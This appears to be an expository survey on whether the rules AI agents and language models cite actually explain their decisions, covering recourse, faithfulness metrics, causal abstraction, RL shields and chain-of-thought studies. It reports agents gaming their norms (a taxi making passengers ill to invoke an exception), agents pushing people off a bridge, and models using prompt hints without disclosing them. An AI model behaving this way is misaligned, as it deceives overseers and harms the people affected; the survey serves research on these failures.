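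The answer key covers sufficiency and minimality but not which rule the gateway used. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, measured that separately. This time the models could read the GlassGate rules, in order, and explained 100 blocked requests that each had at least two reasons. Five models with downloadable weights gave at least one complete, valid reason in 75% to 99% of their explanations, but gave the reason from the rule that decided the case in only 36% to 59%. Haiku gave the deciding rule's reason in 95%, and when Arunkumar reversed the order of the rules, it usually switched to a different reason, as it should. Whether a model passes this test seems to depend on whether it takes the order into account. A reader who checks only that the cited rule applies will not notice whether that rule decided the case.

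### True reasons that leave the applicant denied

Arunkumar's study is mainly about what happens when someone acts on an explanation. In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has more than $100,000 in assets and also owns a home it could live in. Under the federal rules, either fact alone bars admission. The language model Gemma-4-12B, given the rules and the application, explained that the family's assets were over the limit. The explanation was true and cited the right regulation, but if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the housing agency will deny it again because of the home.

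Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision while the person still asks for the same thing. The explanation must therefore include at least one changeable fact from every sufficient reason for the denial. This is different from giving a sufficient reason. In the GlassGate request, changing both the access level and the destination would get the email through, although those two facts together are not either of the sufficient reasons for blocking it. The prior violations and the access level together are a sufficient reason, but the email would still be blocked if both were changed.

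The study covers seven rule systems. Four control access to software, and three decide eligibility for food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of the systems, when several reasons for denial applied, an applicant who was told only one correct reason and fixed it would still be denied at least 96% of the time. In the seventh, all the reasons for a denial depend on the same fact, so changing that fact removes them all.

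Twenty models wrote 141,750 explanations. For denials with several reasons, the leading models' explanations were recourse-valid 92% to 99% of the time by default, compared with 23% to 70% for the smallest models. The leading models averaged only 84% when a denial had four or more independent reasons. This is awkward for credit refusals, because the official commentary on Regulation B says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

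Checking whether the cited reasons are correct was almost useless for finding the failures. Each check was scored by how often it rated an explanation that would help the applicant above one that would not, so guessing gives 0.5. A check for whether the explanation named a rule that had really fired scored 0.49. This is because, as in the housing case, the rule that matters is the one the explanation leaves out, and inspecting the cited rule cannot reveal it. Explanations that covered one reason in full were recourse-valid 49% of the time, compared with 48% for those that covered none. When a denial had only one reason, the same check scored 0.93 on the smaller models' explanations.

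Three language models acting as judges did little better when asked whether the reasons were correct. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations one of the top two ratings out of five. When Arunkumar asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge, GPT-6 Luna, scored 0.97 and the weakest scored 0.67. Telling the models to name every rule behind the denial also raised the share of recourse-valid explanations, by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open models that had started below 90%.

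Recourse validity is a generous standard because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would work, even one it doesn't suggest. When three of the smaller models told applicants what to change and Arunkumar followed the advice exactly, it worked for only about 60% of the explanations that had passed.

The statement about the family's assets meets three of the four conditions. The rule applied, it was sufficient, and it was among the rules that fired according to Arunkumar's check. But it was not decisive, and the family needed to know that. Most people who hear "we refused you because of X" will assume they would have succeeded without X, so an agency that knows otherwise should add that X was one of several reasons.

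### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

Researchers who measure faithfulness in neural networks face the same choice between sufficiency and necessity, often without putting it that way. The two tests that keep or delete the words an explanation picks out differ in just this way. Write *s*(*x*) for the model's confidence in its answer when it reads the whole text *x*, and let *R* be the words in the explanation. The scores are:

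sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(only *R*)

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

A good explanation has a low sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two can conflict with a small example, which works out as follows for a four-word text that the model classifies with a confidence of 1:

| Words in the explanation | Confidence with only these words | Confidence without them |
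|---|---|---|
| Second and third | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Third and fourth | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The second and third words score best on the sufficiency test, because keeping only those words preserves slightly more confidence. The third and fourth score best on the comprehensiveness test, because removing them lowers confidence much more. A third accepted measure is how well an explanation predicts the effect of deleting each word singly. The explanation that scores best on this measure gives most weight to the first and second words, which do worst on both of the other tests.

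Sufficiency and necessity tests also disagree about the doubly blocked email, though neither result is wrong and no confidence scores are involved. The prior violations and the access level rank higher on a sufficiency test because fixing them forces a block, even though changing them doesn't lift it. The access level and the destination rank higher on a necessity test because changing them lifts the block, even though fixing them doesn't force one.

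A list of words can mean either that the answer depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, so better measurement will not settle this kind of dispute. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on what the explanation is for. Congress wanted US credit notices to discourage discrimination, which requires the lender to disclose what it actually relied on. It also wanted them to help applicants see where they fell short, which requires something an applicant can usefully change. The first purpose fits best with the condition about the computation, and the second with decisiveness, so one short list of reasons may not serve both.

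In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) test language models' explanations of their own decisions for necessity and sufficiency separately. To test necessity, they change a factor the model named and check whether its output changes. To test sufficiency, they keep that factor, remove other information, and check whether the output stays the same. Reporting both results seems wiser than combining them into one score because, as Arunkumar points out, when several independent rules lead to the same decision, every single factor will fail the necessity test, even those that a perfectly accurate explanation would name.

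### Swapping the state that stands for the rule

All these tests change an agent's inputs and observe its outputs. They can't establish that the agent used a rule, since two agents with the same outputs may compute them differently. An engineer can check the gateway's log of rules, but a neural network has no such log, so researchers intervene on its internal states.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe the theory behind this in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Their main example is a puzzle that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm for this checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. A neural network that solves the puzzle may or may not work this way.

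To find out, researchers look for the part of the network's internal state that might stand for "the second pair matches". They run the network on two matching pairs, for which the correct answer is yes. They also run it on a case in which the second pair doesn't match, copy that part of the internal state, and paste it into the first run. The first run's input still has two matching pairs, but if the network uses the algorithm, its answer should change to no. Researchers repeat this for many pairs of runs and calculate the share in which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes this share, called interchange intervention accuracy, as a graded measure of faithfulness.

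The general condition is that

τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*))

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm, *i* is a change inside the network, and ω(*i*) is the corresponding change to the algorithm. The function τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's terms. So changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same outcome as running the algorithm with the corresponding change. If this holds for all the relevant changes, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

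Researchers could run the same test on the shopping robots. They would look for an internal state that represents "these goods are unpaid". They would then stop the robot at the door with an unpaid watch and replace that state with the corresponding one from a visit when it had paid. A robot that follows the rule against shoplifting should then walk out.

But in a shop where paying always switches off the tag, the tag-avoiding robot would pass this test too. The researchers would have found the state that represents "this tag is live" and labeled it "unpaid", and every swap would have gone as predicted. To catch the mistake, they would need to copy the state from a visit on which the robot had paid but the till had failed to switch off the tag. Pasting in that state will make the robot leave if the state represents payment, but not if it represents the tag. Researchers who look inside the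 agent therefore still have to think of a situation in which the two rules differ.

### The objection that any network matches any algorithm

A network rarely stores "the second pair matches" in a single dedicated neuron. In earlier work on the matching puzzle, Geiger and others found no fit to the algorithm when they treated groups of neurons as its variables. They found one after rotating the space of neuron activations so that each variable corresponded to a direction in that space. The result therefore depends on which translations between activations and variables researchers allow.

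Geiger and colleagues show that an exact translation can make an unused part of a circuit look essential. Their circuit has two internal parts. One works out whether the first pair of objects matches, and the other works out the final answer directly from all four objects. The output copies the second part, so the first has no effect on it. Yet the two parts together contain enough information to recover whether the second pair matches, so an exact translation can turn this circuit into the step-by-step algorithm. Under this translation, the first part becomes an essential step, but "changing" that step now means rewiring the part that produces the answer. Similarly, a robot could contain an accurate theft detector that has no influence on its actions, and a sufficiently permissive translation would make the detector look like the basis of the decision.

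*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a formal version of this worry. If researchers may use any translation, then under fairly mild assumptions every network matches every algorithm that gives the same outputs. The main assumption is that each layer of the network keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart. A powerful enough translation can then extract the whole input, work out what the algorithm would do, and choose an internal state that makes the network do it. The network seems to follow the algorithm, although the translation did the computing. In tagged shops the tag-avoiding robot acts just as the rule against theft requires, so if its network meets the assumptions, some translation would make it look as if it were following that rule.

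Sutter and colleagues also found such translations in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested tracks the order in which the names appear. With flexible, non-linear translations, it matched language models with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, even when the models had random weights and no training. With linear translations, which can do little more than rotate the space, the match was close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

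The usual reply is to allow only simple translations. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses only linear ones, on the ground that a match found with a non-linear one is weaker evidence. Geiger and colleagues agree that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which translations we allow. They say the choice should depend on what we want from the explanation, especially help in predicting how the network will behave in new cases. They add that, as of 2025, nobody had found a pretrained large language model that stores this kind of variable non-linearly, although some smaller networks do.

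Sutter and colleagues concede part of this. Their theorem shows only that a suitable translation exists. The proof relies on perfect information about the network, which amounts to extreme overfitting, and it doesn't guarantee that the translation will work on new inputs. Their experiments did score the translations on fresh examples, and the random networks still passed, but those examples came from the same task. A more demanding test would be to fit the translation in one kind of situation and try it in another, such as fitting it on shops with tags and trying it on market stalls.

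Simple translations can mislead as well. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear translations join causally unrelated features into a pathway that imitates the variable researchers are looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Translations limited to rotation avoid some of these errors but miss variables that the network stores in more complicated ways. A successful swap is therefore good evidence that the computation ran through a rule if the translation is simple and the match holds in new kinds of situations, though it is much weaker evidence than a planner's own record.

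### What each view would accept as proof

Someone who wants justifications computed from the agent's own objective would insist on the fourth condition. For the blocked email, the proof is the gateway's log, which shows that the external-sharing rule matched and that the gateway stopped there. For a planner, the proof is a comparison between what the agent did and the best alternative, calculated with the same rules. This standard doesn't require the rule to be decisive. If a robot has rules against theft and against setting off alarms, and both rank above its errand, it would still leave the watch on the shelf if either rule were deleted. The planner can truthfully cite either rule, though it should mention both to an owner who is thinking of changing its rules.

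On the predictive view, the log is irrelevant. GlassGate blocks the same requests whatever the order of its eight blocking rules, so knowing which one it checked first doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. A series of altered requests counts as proof if the results match what the cited rules imply. The housing explanation doesn't meet this standard, although every word of it is true, because a family that believes it will expect to get in once its assets are lower. A rule that played no part in the computation would meet it, provided that the predictions held up in situations where rival rules predict something different.

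Those who judge a justification by its reasons would ask for the housing regulation and the family's bank statement. These documents establish that the rule applied and was enough to bar admission, and anyone can check them without knowing what the agency's software did. But Babic and colleagues, who defend this view, also want people to be able to contest decisions, and one sufficient reason is not always enough for that. The family could refute the agency's justification by proving that the agency overstated their assets, and still be ineligible on another ground. To make contesting worthwhile, the agency would have to state every ground sufficient for the refusal, including any that its software never checked.

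## What a cited rule explains when rules only constrain a learned policy

GlassGate and the shopping planner decide by rules alone. Agents in more complicated environments usually learn their behavior, and engineers add written rules to constrain it. When one of these agents cites a rule, the rule may explain the whole decision, a small part of it, or only something that happened in training.

The learned part is typically a table or neural network that estimates, for a state *s* and an action *a*, how much reward the agent will collect in the long run if it takes *a* now and then carries on as usual. Researchers write this learned value as *Q*(*s*, *a*). Without rules, the agent simply takes the action with the highest *Q*. Designers can add rules in three ways:

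- The rules remove some actions before each decision, and the learned policy picks among the rest.
- The rules reduce the agent's reward during training whenever it breaks them. Afterwards they survive only as lower learned values for the actions they punished.
- The rules add a cost at the moment of decision, and the agent takes the action with the highest *Q* after subtracting that cost.

### What a filter can explain

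Engineers call a filter of this kind a shield. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a module that changes or rejects unsafe actions before they reach the environment. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let π(*s*) be the action that the learned policy prefers in state *s*, and let ∇(*s*) be the set of actions that the shield allows. The shielded policy π′ must always choose from ∇(*s*), and

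if π(*s*) ∈ ∇(*s*), then π′(*s*) = π(*s*)

If the shield allows the learned policy's first choice, the agent does what it would have done without rules. Suppose engineers add a filter against theft to the robot that learned to keep live security tags away from doors. In a shop with tags, the filter removes "take the watch", but the robot wouldn't have taken it anyway. The robot can truthfully say that the rule removed that option, but not that it would have taken the watch without the rule.

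It is easy to check whether the filter changed the action if the agent stores the learned policy's first choice before the filter acts. The filter changed the action if and only if it blocked that choice.

A filter can also explain an action when it rules out every alternative. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a vehicle with an obstacle 4 meters ahead. A series of small decision trees explains the filter, which the paper calls a shield. The top tree classifies the situation as critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 meters away. The next tree shows that only braking is safe because the distance is under 5 meters. If the user asks why the vehicle can't keep its current speed, a third tree shows that it would then be too close to avoid a collision, even by braking.

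Here the shield is enough to explain the braking, whatever the learned policy preferred. In situations that the top tree classifies as safe, the shield allows every action, so it doesn't explain the choice. Rieder and colleagues offer to explain only why certain actions are dangerous, not the full intent of the learned policy.

### The normative narrator

Neufeld and van Berkel (2026), in *Normative Narrator*, apply a filter to norms that can conflict, and attach a module that explains the result. Their agent is a simulated taxi that learns to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination, in weather that can turn into a hurricane. At each step, the system does the following:

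1. A labeler lists the facts that would hold for each available action, such as "there is a hurricane" or "this move leads toward the shelter".
2. The system combines these facts with knowledge of the map and with the norms. Some norms state duties, while others define terms. A hurricane counts as an emergency, for example, and home counts as a safe place if there is no risk of flooding.
3. A logic solver works out, separately for each action, everything that would be true and everything that would be obligatory if the taxi took that action. The result is called an answer set.
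4. The system counts the violations in each answer set, adding one for every unmet obligation and one for every broken prohibition.
5. It keeps the actions with the fewest violations. The taxi therefore always has an allowed action, even when every action breaks some norm.
6. If several actions remain and they all break a norm, the system can compare the values that the broken norms promote. The designers rank these values in advance.
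7. The learned policy picks from the actions that are left.

The explanation has two tiers. The "illative" tier gives the facts, the duties that apply, and the number of violations as reasons for each action. The "dialective" tier explains why the reasons for the alternatives were not enough, using a trace of the norms that applied and, if needed, the comparison of values.

In the published example, a passenger asks the taxi to go east to a hotel during a hurricane. The taxi goes west, toward the shelter, and the passenger demands an explanation. The taxi has a duty to be somewhere safe and, failing that, to head there. It also has a duty to be at the passenger's destination and, failing that, to head there. Since it can't be in either place yet, the violations add up like this:

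| Duty | West, toward the shelter | East, toward the hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Be at a safe place | Broken | Broken |
| Head toward a safe place | Kept | Broken |
| Be at the destination | Broken | Broken |
| Head toward the destination | Broken | Kept |
| Violations | 3 | 3 |

The count is tied, so the system compares values. Going east or north opposes Safety, and going west opposes Duty, which ranks lower. That leaves only west, so the norms completely explain the turn.

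Neufeld and van Berkel had to remove one norm to produce this tie. Their full set includes a permission not to be at the destination in an emergency, which cancels both duties about the destination. With that permission, west has one violation and east has two, so the system chooses west without comparing values. The taxi goes west in either case, but "Safety outranks Duty" would be a false explanation of its choice under the full set. An explanation module needs exactly the norms that were in force when the agent acted.

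Over 100 test episodes, the full set of norms had these effects:

| | Without the narrator | With the narrator |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers delivered | 98% | 55% |
| Not at a safe place in an emergency | 10.01 | 7.98 |
| Not heading toward a safe place | 6.97 | 0 |
| Not at the destination | 2.66 | 6.24 |
| Not heading toward the destination | 0.39 | 0 |

The last four rows are average violations per episode. The narrator eliminated violations for heading the wrong way, the only ones a taxi can always avoid, and the total fell from about 20 to 14. But the taxi delivered far fewer passengers because it sometimes waited at a safe place until the episode ran out of time.

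The explanation module answers questions about one action in one state, so it can't explain why a passenger never arrived when no single action accounts for it. Neufeld and van Berkel leave explanations over time to future work. They mention agents that learn to break a norm now to avoid more violations later, which a count of the present violations can't explain.

### What the narrator leaves out

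Suppose the shelter is to the southwest, so that both west and south lead toward it. The two actions break the same norms and promote the same values, and the filter passes both to the learned policy. The taxi goes south. The narrator can correctly explain why the taxi didn't go east, but it can't explain why it went south rather than west. The learned policy may have favored south because there are fewer walls that way, or because most of the taxi's passengers in training wanted to go there. If the taxi had gone west, the explanation would have been essentially the same.

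Neufeld and van Berkel distinguish between asking why the agent did one thing rather than another and asking why it *should* have. The narrator can explain why the taxi should have taken one action rather than another whenever the norms favor that action, but it can explain why the taxi did take it only to the extent that the filter determined the action.

In its training mode, the same module doesn't filter actions. It still works out which actions have the fewest violations, but it lets the taxi take any action and penalizes it for taking one outside that set. The explanation module's input is a state and an action, which don't show whether the filter was on, so a passenger could receive the same account of the westward turn from a taxi with no filter. The account would be a good argument for going west in both cases, but it would describe how the taxi made the decision only if the filter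 was on.

### When the rule exists only in training

Punishing violations during training is a common way to teach an agent norms. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, does this with a normative supervisor. At each step, the supervisor translates the situation and the norms into logical statements, and a theorem prover determines whether to punish the agent. The agent learns to avoid violations as an objective separate from its ordinary task, and Neufeld found that the method worked regardless of the size of the punishment.

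Deleting the norms after training would not change the agent's behavior. The agent can truthfully say that its designers punished an action in training, and perhaps that it avoids the action as a result, but it would be false for it to say that it checked the rule and found the action forbidden.

Even the historical claim needs care, because a punishment doesn't determine what the agent learns from it. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, warns of "norm avoidance", in which an agent games its norms. In some of the test cases, the agent itself can bring about the circumstances that defeat a norm. For example, a taxi allowed to speed when a passenger is ill could learn to drive in a way that makes passengers ill, and then correctly cite the exception.

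*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) gives an example of a misleading fit between behavior and rule. In its simulation, an agent delivers a package across a river. The agent can push people off a bridge, and people may also fall into the water and need rescuing. One version learned from a single reward that combined all its tasks and weighted the ethical ones heavily enough to put them first. When someone was in the water and this agent was one step from the delivery point, it walked around that point on its way to the rescue.

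The rule "rescue comes before delivery" fits this behavior perfectly, but crossing the delivery point wouldn't have made the rescue less likely in a real river. Dargasz suspects the agent avoided the delivery point because every training episode ended as soon as it delivered the package, so it would have lost the reward for the rescue.

A filter can similarly affect the learned policy if it is active during training. Another of Dargasz's tests had two bridges, with a person always standing on the left one. An agent trained without a filter kept trying to enter the left bridge after Dargasz switched the filter on, and it made no deliveries in 1,000 episodes. An agent trained with the filter learned to use the bridge on the right and delivered every time.

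This second agent could reasonably have said that it took the right bridge "so as not to push the person on the left one", since the filter had kept it off the left bridge throughout its training. But when Dargasz moved the person to the right bridge, the agent still crossed there, with 438 pushes over 1,000 episodes. The agent had learned only a route from the rule, and its filter, itself a neural network, had not learned to treat the right bridge as dangerous.

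### The removal test

When rules add a cost at the moment of decision, anyone who can see the numbers can test a citation directly. Let *w*ᵢ be the weight of rule *i*, and let *v*ᵢ(*a*) be the number of times that action *a* breaks it. The agent chooses the action with the highest

score(*a*) = *Q*(*a*) − Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ(*a*)

To test whether a cited rule was decisive, set its weight to zero, leave everything else alone, and see whether a different action now has the highest score. If not, the rule was idle in that decision. For a chosen action *a* and an alternative *b*, removing rule *j* puts *b* ahead exactly when

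*w*ⱼ[*v*ⱼ(*b*) − *v*ⱼ(*a*)] > score(*a*) − score(*b*)

The left side is the extra penalty the rule adds to the alternative, and the right side is the chosen action's lead over that alternative. The rule is decisive if, for at least one alternative, the extra penalty is larger than the lead.

Take a shopping robot that has learned about security tags and also has a written rule against theft with a weight of 5. It has paid for the glasses and can either leave the watch or take it unpaid. Here are its decisions at a market stall, where nothing has a tag, and in a shop, where the watch has a live one:

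| | Market stall | Shop with tags |
|---|---|---|
| Learned value of leaving the watch | 6 | 6 |
| Learned value of taking it | 9 | 3 |
| Score of taking it, with the rule | 4 | −2 |
| Choice with the rule | Leave it | Leave it |
| Choice without the rule | Take it | Leave it |

At the stall, leaving the watch has a lead of 2 over taking it, but only because the rule adds a penalty of 5 to taking it. Without the rule, the robot would have stolen the watch, so its explanation, "I left it because taking it would have been stealing", is true in every sense that matters to its owner.

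In the shop, leaving the watch scores 8 higher than taking it even before the rule's penalty of 5 for taking it, so the robot would have left the watch anyway. The robot gives the same justification, and the rule did enter into the calculation, but it only widened the existing gap. A more accurate statement would be "taking it would have been stealing, though I wouldn't have taken it in any case".

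The test has to include every available action, since removing the rule might favor some third option. It also has to use the agent's actual weights and learned values, which an outside text generator may not have. With those, the test takes little computation, because the agent only has to add up its scores again without the rule. As with the doubly blocked email, removing either of two rules can leave the decision unchanged even though removing both would change it, so it makes sense to test them jointly as well.

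### A rule counted twice

The removal test can also make a rule seem to have no effect when the rule has already shaped the policy in training. Neufeld and van Berkel report that punishing violations in training and also filtering actions afterwards can improve performance significantly, so designers have good reason to do both. The better the agent learns to follow the rule in training, the less often the filter will change its actions.

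Two robots in the shop have both learned a value of 3 for taking the watch. One learned it from alarms, and the other from punishments for theft in shops with no alarms. Removing the written rule changes nothing for either robot, because 3 is still less than 6. But only the second robot's restraint comes from a rule against theft.

To tell them apart, designers can split up the reward before training begins. As *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes, they write the reward as a sum of meaningful parts, and the agent learns a separate value for each:

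*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ_c *Q*_c(*s*, *a*)

where *c* runs over the kinds of reward. For the two robots, the parts might be:

| Part of the value of taking the watch | Learned from alarms | Learned from punishment for theft |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the errand | 9 | 9 |
| Setting off an alarm | −6 | 0 |
| Punishment for theft | 0 | −6 |
| Total | 3 | 3 |

Extending the test by removing both the written rule and the punishment for theft raises the second robot's value for taking the watch to 9. If leaving the watch is worth 6 and involves neither alarms nor punishments, the second robot now takes it, but the first still leaves it.

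This is good evidence about what the robot's present values contain. It doesn't show what the robot would have learned without the punishments, because each part estimates future reward on the assumption that the robot keeps its current policy. A robot never punished for theft might have learned to visit different shops, and the only way to find out is to train one that way.

### Agents built to act for reasons

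Some researchers want agents to reason about what they ought to do before the learned policy chooses an action. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, propose an agent with explicit rules that link facts to duties. In the river simulation, a person in the water is a reason to rescue them, and a person on the bridge is a reason to wait. The agent also has a ranking of these rules, based on a logic by the philosopher John Horty.

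The agent first finds the rules whose conditions hold. Duties conflict if no single next action satisfies them all, and a higher-ranking rule defeats a lower-ranking one that conflicts with it. The remaining rules determine which actions are permitted, and the learned policy chooses among them. When the agent makes a mistake, a "moral judge" can tell it what it should have done and why, for example "you should have rescued that person because they were drowning". The agent then adds the corresponding rule if it is missing and ranks it above the rules it had followed.

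Baum and colleagues call an action internally justified if the reasons the agent has favor it overall, and externally justified if the reasons that actually exist favor it overall. The architecture is meant to guarantee internal justification. This is an advantage over a single learned policy, since a person can read, dispute and correct the rules. But the guarantee is only that the agent's actions conform to its reasons, and an action can conform to a reason without being done for that reason in Davidson's sense.

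One of their cases shows how much a citation can leave out. Someone is drowning, someone else is on the bridge, and the agent hasn't yet learned which duty ranks higher, so it picks one at random. Suppose it picks the duty to wait. This rules out only "down", which would take it onto the square of the person on the bridge, and leaves five actions. In Dargasz's version, the agent might now go left because that brings it closer to the delivery point. "I went left because there was a person on the bridge" would explain only why the agent didn't go down. It would leave out the random draw that put the person on the bridge ahead of the person in the water, and the package delivery that led the agent to go left.

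Duties to achieve something give the reasons more control over what the agent does. In Dargasz's implementation, a duty to rescue switches control of the agent to a separate neural network trained only on rescues. Someone fell into the water in 631 of 1,000 test episodes, and the agent carried out 631 rescues. If the rule about drowning people were deleted, the agent would keep delivering packages, so "I turned back because someone was in the water" is normally a faithful explanation.

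The rule explains why the agent sets off on a rescue, but not how it carries it out, including which direction it takes. Dargasz moved the place where people fell in from the lower shore to a bridge, without retraining the rescue network. People fell in during 396 episodes, but the agent managed only 99 rescues because it kept heading for the old spot.

The learned network can even affect which duties appear to conflict. The agent counts only the next step selected by its rescue network as fulfilling the duty to rescue. If that step would push someone off the bridge, the agent concludes it can't fulfill both duties and follows the duty to rescue, which ranks higher. In the main test, this conflict arose 44 times, and the agent pushed people off the bridge 44 times.

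Yet the agent in this simulation had enough time to wait for the bridge to clear and still reach the person in the water. The agent with a single combined reward learned to do that. It pushed nobody and completed a rescue in all 874 episodes where someone fell in. Dargasz defends giving rescue strict priority, arguing that the moral judge did not know how long people could stay afloat. If the duty is to reach the person as fast as possible, it did conflict with the duty not to push anyone. But a bystander who hears "I couldn't avoid pushing him and still rescue her" will assume that waiting would have let her drown.

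### GRACE

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, extend this approach to agents of almost any kind, including language models. They object to the "flattening" of practical and moral considerations into one opaque policy. GRACE divides the work among three modules:

1. The Moral Module applies explicit rules to the situation and lists the permitted types of action.
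2. The Decision-Making Module, which contains the original agent, proposes a specific action.
3. The Guard checks whether the proposal belongs to a permitted type, and can reject it.

Because the modules exchange separate outputs, engineers can store what the Moral Module permitted, what the agent proposed, and whether the Guard intervened. These records contain most of what someone would need to check a citation. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that hard guarantees for the learned module are difficult or impossible, so they add the Guard. The Guard's check may be exact in simple settings and only probabilistic in others.

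The main example is an imaginary AI therapist whose patient says he plans to hurt himself and asks it not to intervene. The therapist has one rule to report foreseeable harm and another to respect the patient's wishes, and nobody has ranked one above the other. The Moral Module therefore permits either response, and the Decision-Making Module chooses between them. It may weigh how serious the risk is and whether intervening would work, but it may also weigh its own therapeutic objective.

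Suppose the AI therapist calls the emergency services and says that it had a duty to report foreseeable harm. That rule is in the system and applied here, and the Moral Module permitted acting on it. But if the therapist had done nothing, it could have cited the patient's wish with the same backing. In either case, the rule explains why the response was permitted, and only the learned module could explain why the therapist chose it. To justify its choice honestly, the therapist would also have to say that the rules allowed either response. Jahn and colleagues provide a remedy for the next patient by letting a human adviser object to the decision and have the rules ranked.

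### Causes that no rule describes

Even a perfect account of the rules and rewards would miss some causes of a learned agent's behavior. One of these is error in the learned values. The common method called Q-learning starts with arbitrary estimates and improves them after each step:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

*r* is the reward the agent just received, *s*′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in *s*′. γ is again the discount factor, and α controls how far each experience moves the estimate. Since each estimate depends on other estimates, an error in one state's estimate can spread to the estimates for states that lead to it.

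Suppose a robot has two permitted routes home. The first is worth 6.2 and the second 6.0, but the robot estimates them at 5.9 and 6.1, so it takes the second. The rules allow both routes and the first earns more reward, so only the robot's estimation error explains its choice.

Errors in the robot's value estimates can also change the result of the removal test. If the robot has rarely visited market stalls, it might estimate the value of taking an untagged watch at 5 when it is really 9. The rule against theft is then idle at the stall, because leaving the watch is worth 6. After more visits, the estimate rises above 6 and the rule becomes decisive, though the rule hasn't changed. A test result is therefore valid only for the estimates the robot had when it made the decision.

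The other cause is deliberate randomness. An agent that always takes its highest-rated action never learns whether another is better, so learning agents usually explore. Under the simplest scheme, the agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the highest-rated one. If ε is 0.1 and a filter leaves four actions, the agent takes the highest-rated action 92.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time. Whenever it takes one of the others, the cause is the random draw. An explanation module that receives only the state and the action will still correctly report that the action broke the fewest norms.

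Designers can switch exploration off when they deploy an agent, but an agent that keeps learning after deployment still needs to explore. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that updates the shield as new data comes in, and that has to consider exploring actions the shield does not currently allow. To explain such an agent's decisions later, its designers would have to store the random draws and the shield version used at each step. With those records, the robot could tell its owner that it had picked up the watch to see what would happen.

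## Whether language models report the rules and factors that moved them

An agent with a separate filter can store what its rules allowed and what its learned policy then chose. A language model working alone leaves no such record. The same network makes the decision and writes the reasons for it, and users can usually see only the written reasons.

The problem is greatest for models trained on written rules. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI taught the company's safety policies to reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before answering. They first trained the models on examples in which the chain of thought discussed the relevant policy, then rewarded answers that complied. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a constitution, which it rewrote in January 2026 to explain why Claude should act in certain ways. Under the constitution, the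 reasoning Claude writes before answering should reflect the true reasoning behind its behavior.

A model trained like this can quote its rules, and those rules did shape it. But it can learn to cite a rule by imitating text that cites it, and learn how to act from the rewards its answers receive. Neither kind of training ensures that the rule it cites produced the act. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to pick a lock may have applied a policy on burglary, or it may have refused because the request resembles others it was penalized for answering in training. It could cite the burglary policy in either case.

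### Changing one factor

Researchers usually test this by changing one thing in the question. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of Jordan, who stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. A model judges what Jordan did and explains that staying late reads as generous. The researchers then insert a word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, and ask again. They compare whether the judgment changed with whether the new explanation mentions the secrecy:

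| | Explanation mentions the secrecy | Explanation leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment changes | Faithful | Omission |
| Judgment stays the same | False emphasis | Faithful |

The test is popular because it needs no access to the model's internals. Like any test of necessity, it can miss a factor if another would have produced the same judgment without it. The "false emphasis" cell also needs careful interpretation, because a model can mention a factor in order to dismiss it. If the judgment did not change, "Jordan did it secretly, but that makes no difference" would be an accurate explanation.

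In a well-known experiment from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always "(A)". Models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but explained their answers by the content of the question. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in the prompts of reasoning models. The models often used a hint without mentioning it in their chain of thought.

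People rarely give an answer's position as a reason for choosing it, so a model trained on human explanations had few examples of this to learn from. More recent experiments also vary factors that a sensible decision maker would openly discuss.

### Whether to look before acting

In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) asked language models to play a professional about to launch a system in a field such as healthcare or fraud detection. The model can launch at once or first inspect safety evidence. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed one loses 150, and calling off the launch earns nothing. The prompt states how likely an inspection is to find a problem, how serious such problems have been in the past, and how many points the model loses by inspecting. Tafveez ran GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 900 versions of this choice,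 five times each, and collected a short rationale for every decision.
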